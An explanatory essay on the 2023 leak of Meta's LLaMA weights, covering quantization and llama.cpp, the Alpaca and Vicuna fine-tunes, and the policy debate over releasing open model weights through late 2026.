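
The four models together have about 117 billion parameters. Meta stored each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the full set should take up about 235 GB, and Presser's download came to 235,164,838,073 bytes. Few people had a computer that could run the larger models at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which makes the files proportionally smaller.

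| Model | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 13.4 GB | 6.7 GB | 3.4 GB |
| LLaMA-13B | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| LLaMA-33B | 65 GB | 33 GB | 16 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 130 GB | 65 GB | 33 GB |

These figures are for the weights alone. A model also needs memory for the text it is processing, about 1 GB for LLaMA-7B at its maximum length of 2,048 tokens.

The first users reduced the weights to 8 bits. Analytics India Magazine reported that the smallest model initially needed close to 30 GB of GPU memory, but quantization software soon allowed it to run on an RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card. A user quoted in Presser's repository ran the 65B model on a single 80 GB A100, which cost $1.50 an hour to rent.

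On 10 March, a week after the leak, the software developer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA without a GPU. He rewrote Meta's inference code in C and C++, using a math library he had been developing since September 2022, and made the program work with 4-bit weights.

Llama.cpp's original 4-bit method divides the weights into blocks of 32. For each block, it stores a scale factor equal to the largest absolute value in the block divided by seven. It then divides each weight by the scale factor and stores the result, rounded to a whole number from −7 to 7. If the largest value is 0.14, for example, the scale factor is 0.02. A weight of 0.045 is 2.25 times the scale factor, so the program stores it as 2 and later reads it back as 0.04. The scale factor adds 32 bits per block, or one bit per weight, which brought the 7B file to 4.2 GB.

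Smaller files also make the model faster. To generate each token, the computer must read essentially all the weights from memory, and on a home computer this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A machine that reads 50 GB per second can generate at most about four tokens per second with the 16-bit version of LLaMA-7B, but about 12 with the 4.2 GB file. Within days hobbyists were running the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, though very slowly.

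In April, Justine (2023) described another improvement to llama.cpp, which lets the program treat the weights file on disk as if it were already in memory, so it can start without first making its own copy of all the weights.

Presser recalled that many people on Twitter thought LLaMA was bad, and he blamed the settings in Meta's sample code. He thought the temperature, which controls how often the program picks less likely tokens, was too high. The code also had no repetition penalty to stop the model from repeating itself. After he changed the settings, he found the output close to GPT-3's, though he did not measure it. LLaMA was still a base model, so a user had to write the beginning of an answer for it to continue. On 6 March Presser predicted that within two years somebody would turn it into something like ChatGPT.

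### Alpaca, Vicuna and the comparison with ChatGPT

A week later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University published *Alpaca*, a model that followed instructions. They started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. They gave samples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it write 52,000 new examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the new examples, which took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

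Five of the student authors compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The researchers acknowledged that the test was limited and that Alpaca often stated falsehoods. For instance, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma. Stanford took its public demo offline about a week after launch because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

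The claim about ChatGPT came from Vicuna, a model that researchers at several American universities and one in Abu Dhabi announced on 30 March. Chiang, Li and colleagues (*Vicuna*, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on a website. The fine-tuning cost around $300. They then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to score the answers of Vicuna and other chatbots to 80 questions. Vicuna received 638 points and ChatGPT 693, so the team advertised "90% ChatGPT quality", with an asterisk and a note that the evaluation was not scientific.

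The 90% figure means less than it appears to. In the same test, GPT-4 gave the original LLaMA-13B 513 points and Vicuna 694. A model that had not learned to follow instructions therefore scored 74% as high as Vicuna, so the scale is too compressed for 92% to mean "nearly as good". GPT-4's verdicts were also inconsistent. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, many of whom had worked on Vicuna, had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only about two-thirds of the time.

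Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the idea behind both models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, including LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that were well represented in the fine-tuning data. Using a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data, which barely improved results.

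The researchers concluded that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. The models wrote fluent, confident and well-organized answers, and raters often did not notice the factual errors. This explains the Vicuna result better than near-equality with ChatGPT does, because it accounts for both the high ratings and the poor test scores. Fine-tuning that cost a few hundred dollars still made Alpaca and Vicuna much easier to use than LLaMA, but most of their knowledge came from the base model.

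### What depended on the leak

Meta gave Stanford's researchers the weights through its application process, VentureBeat reported in *Meta and Google news adds fuel to the open source AI fire*, so they did not need the leak to make Alpaca. Vicuna's developers, who worked at universities, were also the kind of applicants Meta had in mind. Gudibande and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, could have done their research under the same terms.

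These groups also avoided distributing Meta's weights themselves, so on paper all of their projects were compatible with the application process. Stanford at first published only Alpaca's data and code while it asked Meta for guidance. The Vicuna team released a file of differences, which users had to add to the original LLaMA weights to get the finished model. Llama.cpp came without weights, and Justine told new users in her post to request them from Meta.

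The leak let people with no research affiliation run a LLaMA model on a laptop. They had little chance of being approved for access to the weights, and training a replacement was far too expensive. Presser put the price of renting an A100 at around $2 an hour. At that rate, the final training run would have cost about $165,000 for LLaMA-7B and $2 million for the 65B model.

Even fine-tuning soon became possible at home. Updating all of LLaMA-7B's parameters normally takes roughly 100 GB of memory, mostly for the corrections and running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. Alpaca-LoRA, a reproduction of Alpaca that the developer Eric Wang published in March 2023, left the original weights unchanged and trained small additions to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the method trains two grids of 4,096 by 8 and adds their product to the original, so it adjusts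 about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Wang trained about 4.2 million parameters, or 0.06% of the model's total, in a few hours on one gaming GPU.

Some of this would have happened without LLaMA. Later in March the software company Databricks used Alpaca's data to fine-tune GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 that anyone could legally download. GPT-J also learned to follow instructions. But it was a weaker base model, and Gudibande and colleagues' results suggest that no amount of imitation data would have made up for that.

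Meta made the application process unnecessary on 18 July 2023, when it let anyone who accepted its licence download Llama 2 and use it commercially, with some restrictions. The leak had given the public a strong base model about four and a half months earlier. Without the leak, Meta might not have released Llama 2 so openly. Goldman reports that requests from people who wanted to use the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders and led to weekly calls about whether to open the next one. But LeCun and Pineau already favored openness, so the leak may only have strengthened their case.

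## Should model weights be released? The dispute since 2023

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They acknowledged that researchers with a full copy of a model can run tests that closed systems like GPT-4 don't easily allow, and that leaving AI to a few companies could stifle competition. But they thought that, for the time being, developers could respond to abuse more effectively if they kept control of their models.

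They charged mainly that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment", although it should have known that LLaMA would spread. They gave the company nine days to answer nine questions, including whether it had assessed the chance that the weights would reach people it had not approved, how many researchers it had approved, and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered an API, which lets people send prompts to a model on the developer's servers, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to release.

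Meta's *LLaMA Model Card*, a short document about the models and their intended use, partly supports the charge. In it, Meta warned that LLaMA could produce toxic or false text because Meta had not trained it with human feedback, and that developers should not build it into applications without further evaluating the risks. Meta also named misinformation as a possible misuse. But the only mitigation it listed was the Wikipedia-based filtering of the web data, and it did not discuss what would happen if the weights spread beyond approved researchers.

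Meta may have assessed that risk privately, since it said when announcing LLaMA that it was restricting access to prevent misuse. But the application process was its only visible safeguard, and Meta published no plan in case that process failed.

The senators also complained that LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a relative who needed money, which ChatGPT refused to do. That comparison is weak evidence against releasing weights, because LLaMA was a base model, and a base model kept on a company's own servers would probably have written the note too.

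Meta does not appear to have published a reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told employees that week that the company remained committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. A week later VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a commercial version of LLaMA.

Some critics saw the letter as a threat to open research. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" and feared that lawmakers would pressure companies into abandoning open models even without a new law. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, didn't consider LLaMA's release an unacceptable risk. He pointed out that LLaMA was not dramatically larger than GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone may download.

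Size is a poor guide to quality here, because Meta had trained its models on so much text. In Touvron and colleagues' results, GPT-NeoX scored 33.6% on MMLU, about 13 points below LLaMA-13B and 30 below LLaMA-65B, so LLaMA was a big improvement on what the public already had. Manning's other comparison is more persuasive. A state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that he considered even better. If Meta had kept its weights secure, the public would have waited only about three months longer for a model of similar quality.

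### Irreversible release and marginal risk

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the general case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had done more good than harm for most software and most AI models so far, but expected some future models to be too dangerous to release this way. A developer that offers a model through an API can watch for abuse, suspend users and fix a fault for everyone at once. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights, and users can remove the model's safety training by fine-tuning it. A developer can still release the weights later if it waits, but it can't take them back once they are published.

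They suggested alternatives such as releasing a model in stages or giving selected researchers deeper access. Meta had tried something similar with LLaMA, but it sent each approved applicant a full copy of the weights, so a single careless or disloyal recipient could leak them. Selective access is much safer if the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow, and that critics often measured something else. Estimating the marginal risk of phishing, for example, requires knowing how much phishing criminals can already do, how much of it existing defenses stop, and how much an open model would add. The researchers reviewed earlier studies of several kinds of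 misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most had not made the full comparison, so the evidence was too thin to establish the marginal risk. The evidence was strongest for sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, which people were already making with open image generators.

Thin evidence favors openness only if the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. Seger and colleagues would place more of that burden on the developer, because a release can't be undone. Much of the dispute is about who should bear the burden, and more data on past models can't fully settle it, because both sides mainly care about models that don't exist yet.

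Kapoor and colleagues also listed benefits, including more competition, a wider choice of rules for how models behave, and research that needs access to the weights. Li, Patel and colleagues did such research in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads, small units that each gather information from earlier tokens. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and picked the heads whose classifiers were most accurate. As the model wrote answers, they shifted those heads' outputs in the direction associated with truth. This raised Alpaca's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

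Nobody could do this through an ordinary API, which returns only text. But the researchers worked at Harvard, and Meta had set up its application process for people like them. Their work is good evidence for giving the weights to researchers, but much weaker evidence for releasing the weights to everyone.

### Predicted and documented misuse

The senators expected people to use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. By June 2023 they could cite only mild misuse, with people using the model to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations with their matches. Vipul Ved Prakash, who co-founded the AI company Together and had earlier helped build a widely used spam filter, told VentureBeat that spammers would not use LLaMA or any other language model because they had much cheaper methods.

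He was wrong about language models in general. Researchers at Columbia University and the email security company Barracuda estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing about half of the spam Barracuda detected. But their method can't identify which model wrote a message, and spammers could also use ChatGPT. WormGPT, a chatbot that its maker advertised to criminals in mid-2023, reportedly ran on the older open model GPT-J. So the predicted wave of machine-written spam arrived, but there is little evidence that it depended on LLaMA.

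Misuse of an open model is also harder to detect. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer identified 1,140 fake Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT. They found the accounts because some had accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals. A base model would not have produced those refusals, and Meta has no record of what people do with LLaMA on their own computers. The lack of documented misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for LLaMA than it would be for ChatGPT.

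The best-known case is ChatBIT, a model meant to help with military intelligence and decision-making. Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (November 2024) that researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built it by fine-tuning an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Meta said the army's use was unauthorized and broke its acceptable use policy. It also called the role of one outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was spending on AI.

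The first half of that answer shows that a licence can do little against a foreign army. The second half is a fairly good argument about marginal risk, since the researchers had used only about 100,000 military dialogue records and Chinese companies already had strong open-weight models of their own. A few days later, Meta announced that it would let American defense agencies and their contractors use Llama.

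Newer models can do more damage than LLaMA could have. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, produced working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could attempt the same thing.

### What governments did

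In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study open weights. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), the NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Kapoor and colleagues take a similar position.

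The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open weights. It revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in May it dropped a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told agencies to encourage open-weight models, partly because it wanted the world to build on American ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety frameworks, but does not stop them from publishing weights.

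Washington has put more pressure on Chinese developers over the chips they use. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights, of using banned Nvidia chips, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The exemption therefore doesn't cover frontier models,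 as Constantin noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

LLaMA would have fallen far below both thresholds. The table compares it with two of Meta's later open-weight models, using the usual approximations for compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ | Compute per token of use (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 4.0 × 10²² | 0.4% | 0.04% | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
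| LLaMA-65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5.5% | 0.55% | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.2% | 0.72% | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% | 8.1 × 10¹¹ |

LLaMA-65B and Llama 3 8B used almost the same amount of training compute, and their MMLU scores are similar too (63.4 and 66.6). But Llama 3 8B needs an eighth of the compute per token and fits on a gaming GPU, so far more people can run it, and producing a million scam messages with it would be much cheaper. A limit on training compute does not account for this difference, which matters most when a developer publishes the weights.

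At equal training compute, an over-trained model is somewhat worse than a Chinchilla-optimal one, so compute thresholds are, if anything, stricter on it. But small models hardly ever get near the thresholds. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOPs, 14 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. If developers keep finding better data and training methods, such a model could become dangerous while still far below that level.

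### From Llama 2 to Muse Spark

Meta had tried to choose who got LLaMA's weights, but six weeks after the senators' letter it released Llama 2 under a commercial licence. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and it barred anyone from using the model's output to improve a rival language model. This time Meta also published versions trained to refuse harmful requests and a guide for any developer who downloaded the weights. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) found the guide thoughtful but frustratingly unspecific, and observed that Meta was placing a huge amount of trust in the developers who would build on the model.

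Zuckerberg defended this policy in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), published with Llama 3.1. He argued that Meta lost little by giving its models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology the way Meta's apps depended on Apple's. He said open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He thought closing the models would not keep them from China, because its government was good at espionage and the weights fit on a thumb drive.

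A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama in its products with Muse Spark, which it introduced as the first of a new family of models. The public could not download Muse Spark, and outside Meta's own apps only selected partners could use it, through a private preview of an API. According to Fortune (2026), this made it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said that it hoped to open later versions. Constantin reported that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights.

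On 15 October Meta published the weights of a separate version, Muse Spark Open. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, described this as a change of direction, but the change was partial, because the licence limits commercial use and Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance. Zuckerberg's commercial argument had also become somewhat weaker, because Meta was now offering developers its models through an API.

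Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training and met the thresholds of an internal risk framework. This is much more than it reported for LLaMA. Users can undo the safety training, so the risk evaluation matters more, but the announcement does not say whether Meta tested the model with that training undone.

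Muse Spark Open also needs far more hardware than the open models that people ran on laptops in 2023. It has 816 billion parameters, though it uses only 42 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 816 GB. Meta recommends two Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each, which a small company can afford but few hobbyists can.

### Who leads in late 2026

By December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, it identified the first publicly available closed model to match its score. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, released two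 days before, with 323 points and a lag of 177 days. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, with 368 points.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the date and the test. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the number grows by one each day until a better open model appears. An open model had come almost as close before: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024. Using its own index, Epoch AI put the average lag in early 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten on private ones. This suggests that public tests make the gap look smaller than it is, perhaps because developers of open models train on similar questions. Closed laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with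 models they had not released.

A lag of a few months gives defenders little time to prepare. If a closed model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack, people will probably be able to download a model with a similar ability within a year, unless open developers withhold it.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company said it did not want its open weights to extend the frontier of cyber capability, but it also argued that open models help more organizations find flaws in their own software.

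Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the released model with a similar version trained without them, on a test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. Constantin reported that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%. The released model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the remaining improvement probably came from better general coding, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering should be harder to reverse than refusal training, because a user would have to supply the missing material, but it can't easily remove material about attacking software without also removing material about understanding it.

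According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts moved Kimi from above that score to below it, so by this measure its release added little risk. The same comparison would have justified releasing a model that scored 85%, and each higher-scoring open model raises the score that the next developer can call safe.
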